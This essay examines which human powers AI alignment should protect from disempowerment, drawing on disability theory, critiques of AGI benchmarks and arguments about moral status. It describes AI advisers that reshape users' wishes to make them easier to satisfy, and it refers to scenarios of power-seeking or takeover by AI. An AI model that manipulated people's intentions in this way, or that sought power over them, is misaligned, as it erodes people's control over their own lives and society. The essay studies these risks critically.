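# Which human capabilities AI alignment should protect from disempowerment

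## What would it mean to protect human power from more capable machines?

In debates about artificial intelligence, human disempowerment means a loss of people's power to shape their own lives or their society. It can happen suddenly, as in scenarios of machine takeover, or gradually, with no clear turning point. Researchers who want to prevent it have difficulty defining what to protect. As long as people were the best thinkers, "keeping humans in control" could mean leaving the important thinking to them. If AI systems outperform people on every cognitive test, that definition no longer works, and someone has to specify which human powers are worth keeping even where a machine would do the job better. An empowerment target is a specification of this kind that is precise enough to train or test an AI system against.

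AI alignment is the field that would use such a target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, defines alignment as a system's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of its users, its developer or society as a whole. Much alignment research therefore aims to build systems that do what people ask and act in ways people would approve of. But a person whose every request is satisfied can still end up with little power. The system may influence her to ask for less, or important decisions may come to be made where her requests have no effect.

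### When the requests themselves change

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, frame the protection of human power in terms of agency, which is roughly forming one's own aims and acting on them. In their forward-looking version, a person has agency to the extent that she will have several worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to reach the one she picks. They borrow from the political philosopher Philip Pettit and from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on real opportunities.

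They first argue that an AI system that advises someone every day helps shape what she intends. Alignment researchers usually treat intentions as fixed inputs, where the person wants something, the system supplies it, and the person judges the result. But a system that scores well by meeting her wishes can improve its score either by getting better at the difficult things she wants or by making her wants simpler and easier to predict, which is often less work. This can happen without the system lying or seeking power. People can't count on noticing it, because feeling in control is an unreliable guide to actual control, and psychologists can induce a false sense of control in the laboratory.

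A toy simulation illustrates the mechanism. For 10,000 steps, a simulated person chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, while random influences push the value of each action up and down. Left alone, the person keeps using all four. Then an AI adviser starts recommending whichever action looks best, and each recommendation raises that action's value by a two-hundredth of the size of the random influences. By the end, the person almost always chooses the same action and collects more reward than before. This result depends heavily on the set-up. The random influences partly cancel out, but the adviser keeps favouring the action already ahead, so even a tiny bias has a large effect over time. The simulation shows that an honest adviser who knows what someone values can still narrow her choices, given that kind of feedback. It doesn't measure how strongly real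 assistants influence people.

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems score human agency separately from everything else they optimise. Each goal open to a person gets a value based on how much it would add to her well-being and how able she is to reach it. Her agency is the sum of these values. Before recommending an action, the system estimates the resulting sum, multiplying the new value of any goal that would lose value by a penalty factor. The penalty is meant to prevent a large gain on one goal from offsetting the complete loss of another. The published formula does not fully achieve this, because a lost goal has a value of zero, and zero times any penalty is still zero. The penalty therefore affects partial losses but not total ones. Penalising the size of the fall would fix this. It is harder to decide who should make the estimates. Mitelut and colleagues think people will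 be unable to foresee how advanced systems affect their agency, so they assign the task to the systems.

When Mitelut posted a summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the paper had invented a separate problem. The commenter argued that people value having good options and choosing among them, so an AI system that learned human values properly would learn to protect this one too. Mitelut broadly agreed, but answered that human values are flexible and that biology puts no hard limit on how far they can erode. The dispute therefore depends on whether an AI system can change the wish for agency as easily as it can change other wishes. If it can, a system that follows what people currently want will stop protecting their agency around the time they stop minding its loss.

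### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry about whole economies, cultures and states, rather than about an adviser and the person it advises. It argues that these systems serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because the systems have always needed people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture has depended on people to make it and pass it on. Rulers who live off their citizens' work have a motive to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever the rulers' own character.

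Machines that replace human labour, decisions and cultural production weaken that motive. The paper's partial precedent is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income. Because such a government depends less on its people's productivity, it tends to be less accountable to them. Competition also encourages replacement, since an organisation that keeps slower human staff falls behind one that does not. Losses in one area also spread to others. People who lose economic power have less influence on politics, and the resulting laws may reduce their economic power further. All of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its local operator requested.

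Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their say over where society is going, though they may live well, perhaps better than now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure their own basic needs or safety. Relative disempowerment is harder to account for when designing an empowerment target, because income or health figures would not reveal it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, describes its permanent form as a numerous and prosperous humanity that keeps formal authority over its affairs but has lost effective influence over them. It also cautions that depending on AI systems does not by itself amount to disempowerment.

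*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that a society could get from helpful assistants to that condition through ordinary work. Before people compete with autonomous machines, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If these assisted workers produce work that reflects their values less faithfully, but still beat unaided workers on speed or cost, economically important work will drift away from human values while humans are still doing it.

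Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out society's capacity to react. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but omit the feedback that would slow it down, such as political mobilisation or resentment at being pushed around. People in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without resisting, which is not how they have usually responded to disruptive technology. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it is a weaker criticism of the account of what people stand to lose, because some of the best-known ways of resisting depend on being needed. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early years of the process, when people still have that kind of leverage.

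### Power over people and power to act

Machines can gain power without people losing it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, shows that the opposite view confuses two senses of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other has less power by definition. But one party's gain in power-to can increase other people's as well. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and able to do far more than before, and her patients gain years in which to pursue their own plans. Even power-over can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs a team with its consent and for its good.

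The usual case for expecting AI systems to gain power is about power-to, since money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. Showing that humans would lose as a result takes further premises, which Bales looks for in how a system acquires power and what it does afterwards. A system might take scarce resources that people need, or remake the world in ways that suit people badly. It might also seek control over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. How far a system would go depends largely on its goals. A system told to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, while one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, could use nearly everything. Bales thinks the case for expecting such boundless goals, and AI systems strong enough to act on them, is speculative.

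He also divides human disempowerment by what people lose. Domination, in the tradition he draws on from Pettit, means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even when that power goes unused. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation. People can suffer some of these without suffering all of them. Bales imagines AI systems that run the rest of the galaxy and leave people to govern a flourishing Earth. These people have food, friends and self-government, but no say in most of what happens in the galaxy. He thinks that whether to call them disempowered depends partly on whether one finds their situation undesirable.

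Consent also makes it harder to say what should be protected. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is concerned with disempowerment that runaway systems impose, and he explicitly does not assume that humans should always keep power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems at all. Both positions allow for people handing over power willingly, but neither settles how much a person can hand over before she loses something an AI system should have protected.

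### What an empowerment target has to specify

In AI research, "capabilities" usually refers to performance. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines them as the tasks a human or an AI system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Since this definition covers both people and machines, it helps to call a machine's results "AI performance" and a person's score without her usual help "tested ability". Sen and Nussbaum use "capability" to mean a real opportunity to do or be something one has reason to value. A woman who cannot follow a bank statement may have low tested ability in arithmetic and still have the capability to run her own finances, if a friend she trusts goes through the figures with her. An accountant whose country forbids her to open a bank account has the tested ability but lacks the capability. AI could therefore outperform people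 on every test without removing any capability in this sense, and it could also remove many capabilities without changing anyone's test scores.

A hypothetical case shows why the choice matters. Ana has an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. It pays her bills, manages her savings, books her medical appointments and answers her letters. She set it up willingly and can switch it off. She occasionally reviews what it has done and always concludes that it decided better than she would have. It moved her savings when she would have hesitated, and it booked a check-up that she would have put off until spring.

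An empowerment target has to specify which powers it protects, whose powers they are, how to measure them, and whether people must use them or only be able to. Otherwise, no one can say whether Ana's agent respects it.

Ana's bank balance and health have improved, so she can do more with her life, but she makes fewer of the decisions in it. Protecting what she can do and protecting her decision-making could require the agent to handle the next letter from her landlord in opposite ways.

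What an agent does for one person can also affect other people's power. An agent that quickly claims a cancelled appointment for its user takes it from someone else on the waiting list, and the company that runs the agent may gain influence over both people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a single score, from zero to one, for effective human influence, but acknowledges that this score doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. People hold some powers only collectively, such as the power to elect a government.

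AI's effects on human autonomy are hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI, and researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems. Ana's own judgment of the agent is some evidence, but if Mitelut and colleagues are right about how advice reshapes intentions, the agent may have partly shaped the standards by which she approves of it. Formal measures of power, which count the outcomes or goals within a person's reach, don't rely on her feelings, but they require other assumptions.

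We still have to distinguish having a power from using it. The same safety report counts someone as autonomous only if she has meaningful options for influencing her circumstances. Ana has an off switch but has never used it, and she can't know just from having it whether she could still manage her money and letters after several years without practice.

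## What do rankings of minds by ability measure, and why do disability theorists object?

The simplest empowerment target would protect whatever people still do better than machines. Ana would keep the decisions she makes better than her agent does, and the agent would take over the rest. Applying this target requires comparing people with AI systems, one ability at a time. Researchers already make such comparisons to judge how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they usually define as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The most detailed comparisons borrow their methods from human intelligence tests, so they raise some of the same old disputes about what those tests measure and how people use the results.

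### How researchers score AI against people

As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the psychologists who study it in humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of testing. People who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others, and psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for a smaller set of underlying abilities that could explain the pattern. The version of the theory summarised in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has general intelligence at the top,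 16 broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the lowest level.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this map into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. They split each domain into narrower tasks, each worth points, and a human grader decides whether a system has solved them. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next.

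Hendrycks and colleagues list only those two models on the definition's website, so the systems of 2026 have no official score. Other measures suggest that 57% is well out of date. Epoch AI rates GPT-5 at 150.0 on its index and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5, though those points can't be converted into a score under the definition. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) judged a later Anthropic model to be "almost" AGI by the looser standard of being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay with Laura Hiscott, that there was a 50% chance of a system scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

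Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind prefer a different measure, which divides thinking into ten faculties. Some, such as memory and reasoning, overlap with the domains above, while others, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), are new. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and a large sample of adults, under the same conditions. The system's profile would show the percentage of the sample it outperforms on each faculty, with no overall score. So far the researchers have published profiles only for hypothetical systems. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest to build tests for five of the faculties.

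The sample would be demographically representative, except that everyone in it must have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school degree. Burnell and colleagues require this because they want to know how AI systems will perform in real situations, which often call for knowledge that people acquire at school. The restriction sets a higher bar for machines, but it also means that the "human" side of the comparison leaves out people whose intellectual disabilities kept them from finishing school.

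### What a blind or a deaf professor could score

Suppose a blind professor and a deaf professor took the test that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and each got full marks on every task that doesn't need the missing sense. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test for machines and publish no scores for people, so the professors' scores here are inferred from the test's weights. The blind professor would lose all ten points for visual processing and six of the ten for working memory, four of them for remembering images and scenes and two for tasks that combine the senses. The deaf professor would lose ten points for auditory processing, two for remembering sounds, and the two for combining the senses.

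| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Blind professor | Deaf professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
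| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **84** | **86** |

These ceilings are rough. Several of the speed tests use pictures or voices, which would lower both totals. A lenient grader might raise them slightly. The blind professor can say from memory whether the refrigerator is to the left of someone facing the kitchen window, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as visual working memory, and a deaf professor who speaks could earn some of the three points for voice. Even if each professor lost only the ten points for the missing sense, neither could score above 90%.

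Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, and they describe it as functionally impaired by a form of amnesia. They use the example to warn that total scores can mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. By total score, this system would rank above a blind professor who remembers every student she has taught. Reporting the whole profile is sensible, but hers would still contain a zero for visual processing.

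It would be unfair to make too much of the missing points, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the test. Many sighted and hearing professors would also fall short, and a historian who has forgotten her calculus would lose two points for it. The reason for testing some senses and not others is harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and movement because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. But a blind professor fails to caption a photograph because of her eyes or visual pathways, and the test counts this as a lack of mental ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and movement alongside sight and hearing. Testing only sight and hearing suits a digital system that takes in images and sound, but it gives no separate points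 for touch, which many blind people use to read.

AI systems don't see the page either, because they receive text directly as data. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a form of perception worth measuring, with no close human equivalent. They add in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Their method would probably rank the professor low for perception and high for most other faculties, which describes her better than 84% does.

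### Does measuring a machine rank people?

Builders of such tests can reply that scoring a machine places no value on a person. A low mark in visual processing or calculus doesn't make the professor matter less. Tests of AI performance also have a safety purpose. Burnell and colleagues argue that policymakers struggle to write effective rules for AI without a clear picture of what systems can do, and people who fear disempowerment have their own reasons to want early warning. Disability theorists, and critics who draw on their work, raise several separate objections to ranking minds, and this reply answers some better than others.

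Part of the case against ranking minds by ability is historical. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces how people have used mental ability to justify ruling over others, from Aristotle's view that those who lack reason are slaves by nature to the theories that excused European colonial conquest. Francis Galton, who made the first systematic attempt to measure mental ability directly, invented the word "eugenics" for the project of improving the population by controlling who has children. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test to find children who needed special education, not to make fine rankings. A group of American psychologists active in the eugenics movement then adopted it, and one of them, Lewis Terman, published an expanded version in 1916. During the First World War the group tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results to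 rank races by intelligence in a 1923 book, and the book contributed to racial segregation and much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Cave's history is mostly about race, class and sex, although he also describes intelligence testing as the eugenicists' main tool for deciding who was fit to have children. He concedes that the history does not discredit mental testing as a whole, and he doesn't want researchers to give up the word "intelligence". The history does show how fast a test's purpose can change. Binet's test was first used to find pupils who needed help, and little more than a decade later it was being used to sort whole populations. The history can't show whether GPT-5's score of 57% should have been higher or lower.

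Quinn's *Disabling Intelligences* (2026) reviews a 2025 book of the same name by Rua Williams, who works on computing and disability at Purdue University. Williams goes further than Cave, arguing that eugenics divided worthy from unworthy lives and that the project of AI is now producing "a separation between worthy and unworthy minds". If Williams means that every test designer intends this separation, the claim is wrong, since someone can measure a machine's memory without holding any view about people who forget things. Whether cognitive ability affects moral status at all is a further dispute.

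The objection is much harder to dismiss as a claim about how people will use the scores. Burnell and colleagues report the percentage of adults that a system beats. That scale consists of people's results, so placing a machine on it also places people below the machine. This may do no harm in a technical report. But suppose a designer uses the same figures to decide when an AI agent should follow its user's judgement and when it should follow its own. People near the bottom of the scale would then lose authority over their own affairs because of a test built to measure machines.

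Williams also writes about people who judge themselves by such standards, a habit of thought the book calls metaeugenics. In its extreme form, people come to believe that their own destruction would be right. Ana's case is far milder, but she always finds her own decisions worse than the agent's. If she concluded that they were not worth making, she would be treating a ranking of ability as a ranking of who should decide.

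The reply has even less force against Shew, in *Ableism, Technoableism, and Future AI*, because her subject is design. Shew argues that ableism, or discrimination in favour of nondisabled people, shapes engineers' picture of how bodies and minds "properly" function, and so influences what they imagine, including whom they expect AI to benefit. For a user who can't read her bank statement, an engineer who assumes that a properly functioning mind can do so may build an agent that takes over her finances, or perhaps one that drills her in arithmetic. The engineer is less likely to think of an agent that reads the figures aloud, explains the choices and waits for her decision. Williams also warns of what the book calls the "Disability Diversion", where developers justify a product by its promised benefits for disabled people without building it around what those people need or want.

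### Who gets to use their usual tools?

Standardised tests generally examine one person working alone. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a study of how researchers define AGI, reports disability advocates' objection that this overlooks how disabled people perform in a wider social setting. A deaf professor may teach with an interpreter and a blind one with a screen reader, but an unaided test measures what each could do without that support. Most AI benchmarks similarly give tasks to a single system on its own.

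AI researchers face the same difficulty when they test AI systems. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a system has to explore an unfamiliar game-like environment and work out its goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when connected to the test through the standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The adapter is an aid, but few people would treat the lower score as the model's real ability for that reason.

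Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about help, and regard using a search engine to make up for unreliable memory as a workaround that can give a false impression of general ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they acknowledge that this is awkwardly like saying a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands her a calculator. They would at least give human participants the same tools as the AI. But that is different from letting all participants use their usual tools. If the AI has a calculator but no screen reader, a blind participant gets a calculator she may not need and has no way to read the questions.

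Testing without aids measures the wrong thing for an empowerment target, because people live with their aids and helpers. It does make sense for an engineer who wants to find the weak component in a machine. But the reply about measuring machines does not answer the objection about aids, which is the most damaging one for anyone who wants to use tested ability as the target.

### Value choices in a definition of AGI

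Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of AGI can be purely technical, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept. Calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and expresses approval, as the word "healthy" does, so somebody has to decide which abilities deserve approval. They point out that OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid care. Other definitions leave out physical tasks, or assume that a general intelligence should be good at everything, although people differ greatly in how broad their abilities are. The blind professor's score depends on three choices that Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds hidden in the phrase "better than the average human": which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

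Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They acknowledge that equal weights are one of many possible choices and that their examples are specific to English. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept values in a definition but want researchers to state them openly, so that others can disagree. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by a larger group that includes the same three researchers, calls the alternative a trap, in which people present a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show which choices are wrong.

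Concern for safety is a strong reason to test particular kinds of AI performance, but a much weaker reason to use a single score that compares machines with a well-educated adult. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the best standard for assessing risk need not be the best one for tracking progress. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a major cyberattack could arrive before AGI. A regulator worried about pathogens needs a test of work on pathogens, and averaging the result with scores for musical judgement and reaction time would hide it.

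### Is intelligence a single scale?

All such totals assume that different mixtures of strengths and weaknesses can be ranked on a single scale, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are a great many possible goals and environments. To get one number, someone has to sort mental tasks into types, weight the types and combine the results. They argue that for any formula that does this, an equally plausible one will give a very different answer.

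For example, GPT-5's score depends heavily on which domains count. It is 97% (29 of 30 points) if only general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count, 27% (8 of 30) if only the three memory domains count, and 57% if all ten domains count equally. Someone who cares about exam questions could reasonably choose the first set of domains, and someone who wants an assistant that remembers last week could choose memory.

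Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman results in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. "Strange" here means only unlike "us", and they want people to be explicit about who "us" is. Someone who can name the weekday of any date across several centuries may seem strange to a student who can't. People often call such a person a savant, a label that many autistic people dislike because it presents a talent as an exception to a defect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention a proposal to see these talents as part of ordinary human variation. Their comparison of machines with neuroatypical people risks suggesting that some human minds are as alien as software, which they guard against by insisting that familiar thinking is not necessarily better.

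A single score can still be useful for tracking progress between AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many AI abilities improve together as developers use more computing power for training. Where abilities improve together, an index such as Epoch AI's can summarize them without losing much information. A single score is less suited to comparing a machine with a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even comparisons between families of AI models need separate evidence that the test items measure the same thing in each. A verbatim recall task may test memory in a person and access to a stored transcript in a machine. The argument against a single scale therefore holds for comparisons between people and machines, which an ability-based empowerment target would need, even if similar models can be roughly ranked.

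### What a target based on ability would protect

If the alignment target is whatever people still do best, it protects none of Ana's decisions about money, appointments or letters, because her agent handles all of these better than she does. When her landlord writes to propose new terms, the agent can accept or refuse on her behalf, and either choice is consistent with the target. Each better model is likely to shrink the protected area further, even though nobody has decided that Ana should have less say.

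Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming machines at certain tasks for as long as the two work so differently, but these may not be tasks that give anyone power. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether a model gets 544 very easy questions right every time, such as counting blocks or reading a sign. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, managed this 92.4% of the time. An alignment target that protects the remaining human lead would therefore protect Ana's role in tasks like counting blocks but leave decisions about her tenancy to the agent.

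A human lead over AI is also held by particular people. If the best human negotiators can still beat the agent, Ana benefits only if she is one of them or can get help from one. Protecting "human" superiority in negotiation could mean preserving the influence of a few experts over everybody else.

A designer might instead require that each person's own tested ability not fall. This would at least give Ana's agent a reason to let her practise. But if a company withdraws the screen reader a blind woman uses to run her business, she can no longer read her contracts. The requirement would still be met, because the tests never included the screen reader and so her tested ability stays the same.

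Cave points out that very capable AI creates a dilemma for people who have justified their position by their superior intelligence. They must either hand that position to the machines or give up the idea that intelligence entitles anyone to it. An alignment target limited to what humans do best assumes this idea is true, and it fails some people even without AI. A woman with an intellectual disability may never have done better than the people around her at anything the test measures. If power over her own life depended on outperforming others, her relatives, her doctor and her bank could all have taken it from her long ago.

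## If machines think better than people, why should people keep power?

Anyone who thinks that intelligence entitles its owner to power faces a short argument for handing power to machines:

1. A being's moral standing, or its right to decide, depends on its cognitive ability, and more ability brings more of it.
2. AI systems exceed people in that ability.
3. Therefore people have lower standing than AI systems, or a weaker right to decide.

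Arguments about moral standing are separate from arguments about authority. Moral standing, which philosophers usually call moral status, concerns how much a being matters for its own sake, and so what others may do to it. Authority concerns who gets to make a decision. A newborn baby, for example, matters a great deal even though it doesn't get to make any decisions.

Premise 2 is easier to grant for authority than for status. If the relevant ability is knowing what to do with a savings account, Ana's agent already has more of it than she does. Philosophers tend to base status on attributes such as awareness of oneself as existing over time, or the capacity to govern one's actions by reasons. Tests of mathematics or recall don't measure these attributes, and a system could get the top score on every such test without having any experiences. If AI systems did turn out to have more of the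 right attributes than people have, the argument would depend entirely on premise 1.

### Does moral status depend on the mind?

Most people think human beings matter more than animals, and they point to human minds to explain why. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, shows that this explanation fits poorly with their other beliefs. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody proposes killing a human being whose mental capacities and potential are no higher than the chimpanzee's, even to save several lives. McMahan has found no satisfactory justification for this difference in treatment. He argues that species membership alone doesn't justify it, because many people accept that a human fetus lacks the protection an adult has.

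Peter Singer (2009), in *Speciesism and moral status*, concludes that people should replace their belief in the equal value of all human lives with a graduated view that also covers animals. McMahan, by contrast, thinks common beliefs about animals need more revision than common beliefs about people with severe cognitive disabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*.

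Neither Singer nor McMahan ranks cleverer people above others. Singer argues in *All Animals are Equal* that the demand for equality can't depend on people having equal abilities, because they differ by any measure. He bases it instead on giving the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. McMahan knows of nobody who thinks that people with more capacity for autonomy should have proportionally more protection against being sacrificed. But if people rank above chimpanzees because of their mental capacity, something with greater mental capacity might rank above people.

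Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and cerebral palsy, denies that a person's status depends on their capacities. Her *Equality, Dignity and Disability* describes what happened after Sesha, then 32, moved into a small group home. The director saw a carer wheeling Sesha, wrapped in a towel, from the bathroom to her bedroom along a corridor where male residents and staff might pass. The director thought this offended Sesha's dignity, so she had an equipment room further back converted into a bedroom, and Sesha soon moved into it.

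Kittay admired the decision and wondered what justified it. Sesha cannot speak, walk unaided or wash herself, so other people handle her body all day, and she may not have felt any slight. Philosophers have traditionally based dignity on the capacity to shape one's own life, to act as a moral agent or to cooperate on fair terms. Kittay notes that many disabled people show these capacities once they have ramps, support and freedom from prejudice, but that no amount of support seems likely to give them to Sesha. Sesha does enjoy music, and she gives and receives love. Kittay concludes that equal dignity must be "performance invariant", meaning that it doesn't depend on what someone manages to do.

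This doesn't fully answer McMahan, who wants to know what separates a human being from an animal with the same capacities. The story of the towel doesn't show that the animal lacks dignity. *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies*, an outside assessment of their dispute, concludes that each side's real justification is a deep conviction about who counts as a moral equal. The argument about machines is easier to answer because Kittay doesn't need to say anything about animals. If being outperformed by other people doesn't lower Sesha's dignity, then being outperformed by a machine doesn't lower Ana's.

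### Could a more able being outrank a person?

McMahan also imagines "supra-persons", who are further above us mentally than we are above the most advanced animals, and who live longer and can have much better lives. Suppose everyone agreed that killing one innocent person was permissible only if it was the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

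McMahan quotes a reply from Allen Buchanan, who thinks that increasing the traits that make someone a person would produce only "an enhanced person". People already differ widely in reasoning and self-control, and we aren't inclined to give them different moral status because of it. McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about increases in existing traits, but thinks enhancement might also produce new capacities, as evolution did when it turned animal minds into human ones. One of his examples is a being that experiences other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view. He finds the idea that no moral status is higher than ours "too congenial to be true", though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

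If Buchanan is right that increases in existing capacities don't raise moral status, most progress in AI doesn't affect it. A system that remembers more, calculates faster and makes fewer mistakes has more of the capacities people already have. McMahan's possibility requires a new kind of morally important capacity, and better scores on existing benchmarks are not evidence of one.

In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Thomas Douglas (2013) thinks Buchanan's response fails and offers another. Even if the arrival of higher-status beings made it permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances, the distribution of protection against harm across all beings might be no worse. But ordinary people would still have lost some of their protection.

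Their losses might be partly political. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that adults are usually thought entitled to set up institutions too complex for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. By analogy, beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might be entitled to set up institutions that exclude the rest of us. Douglas offers this as a possible harm of enhancement, not as a recommendation. The analogy depends on the existing exclusions being acceptable. Children will join the institutions later, but the disabled adults have strong grounds to object to being excluded. Anyone who thinks it acceptable to exclude those adults for lack of ability has accepted a principle that would also let more capable beings exclude everyone else.

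Greater ability might even lower a being's moral status. The philosopher Jesse Gray proposes that moral status depends on vulnerability, which would give beings that are hard to harm a lower status than ours.

### Equality above a threshold

Many philosophers accept that status requires some mental capacity but deny that more capacity brings more status. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this idea to John Rawls, who compared it to a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the centre. On this view, premise 1 holds only up to a threshold, so AI systems that crossed it would have the same status as people, not a higher one.

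Jeremy Waldron's *One Another's Equals* defends this kind of equality by pointing to four things that he thinks every human being could do, at least to some extent: reason, direct her own life, act morally and love. It is hard to explain why differences in these capacities should matter so much at the threshold but not at all above it.

In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Ian Carter (2021) argues that a society does, and should, base people's status on whether they fall inside the range, not directly on the underlying abilities. He doesn't deny that those abilities come in degrees. He calls the attitude this requires "opacity respect", which means treating a person as opaque by not assessing how able she is. Election officials do something similar when they check that a voter is registered but don't test her grasp of economics.

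Carter is writing about relations between people, but the idea applies easily to Ana's case. An agent that respected her in this way would not keep a running estimate of her judgement and defer to her less as the estimate fell. It would still need to know that she finds bank statements confusing in order to explain them, but it should not use that knowledge to settle whether the decision is hers.

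This protection doesn't cover people below the threshold. Someone has to check at least once whether a person meets it, and anyone who falls short gets no opacity afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that few philosophers would place anyone with a mild or moderate cognitive disability below the threshold. It is also very hard to show that any particular person is below it, because tests can miss forms of thinking that don't show up in speech. But if the threshold is practical reasoning, Sesha may be below it.

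Defenders of equality have tried several ways to include her. Waldron, in *Hard and heart-breaking cases*, stresses that every human life follows a trajectory through infancy, maturity and old age and is exposed throughout to illness and disability, so profound disability is part of the human condition. A familiar weakness of basing status on potential is that being able to become something is different from being it. Some people may also never have had the relevant potential, in any sense that wouldn't include many animals. T. M. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could object to unfair principles on such a person's behalf, but a trustee could do the same for a chimpanzee.

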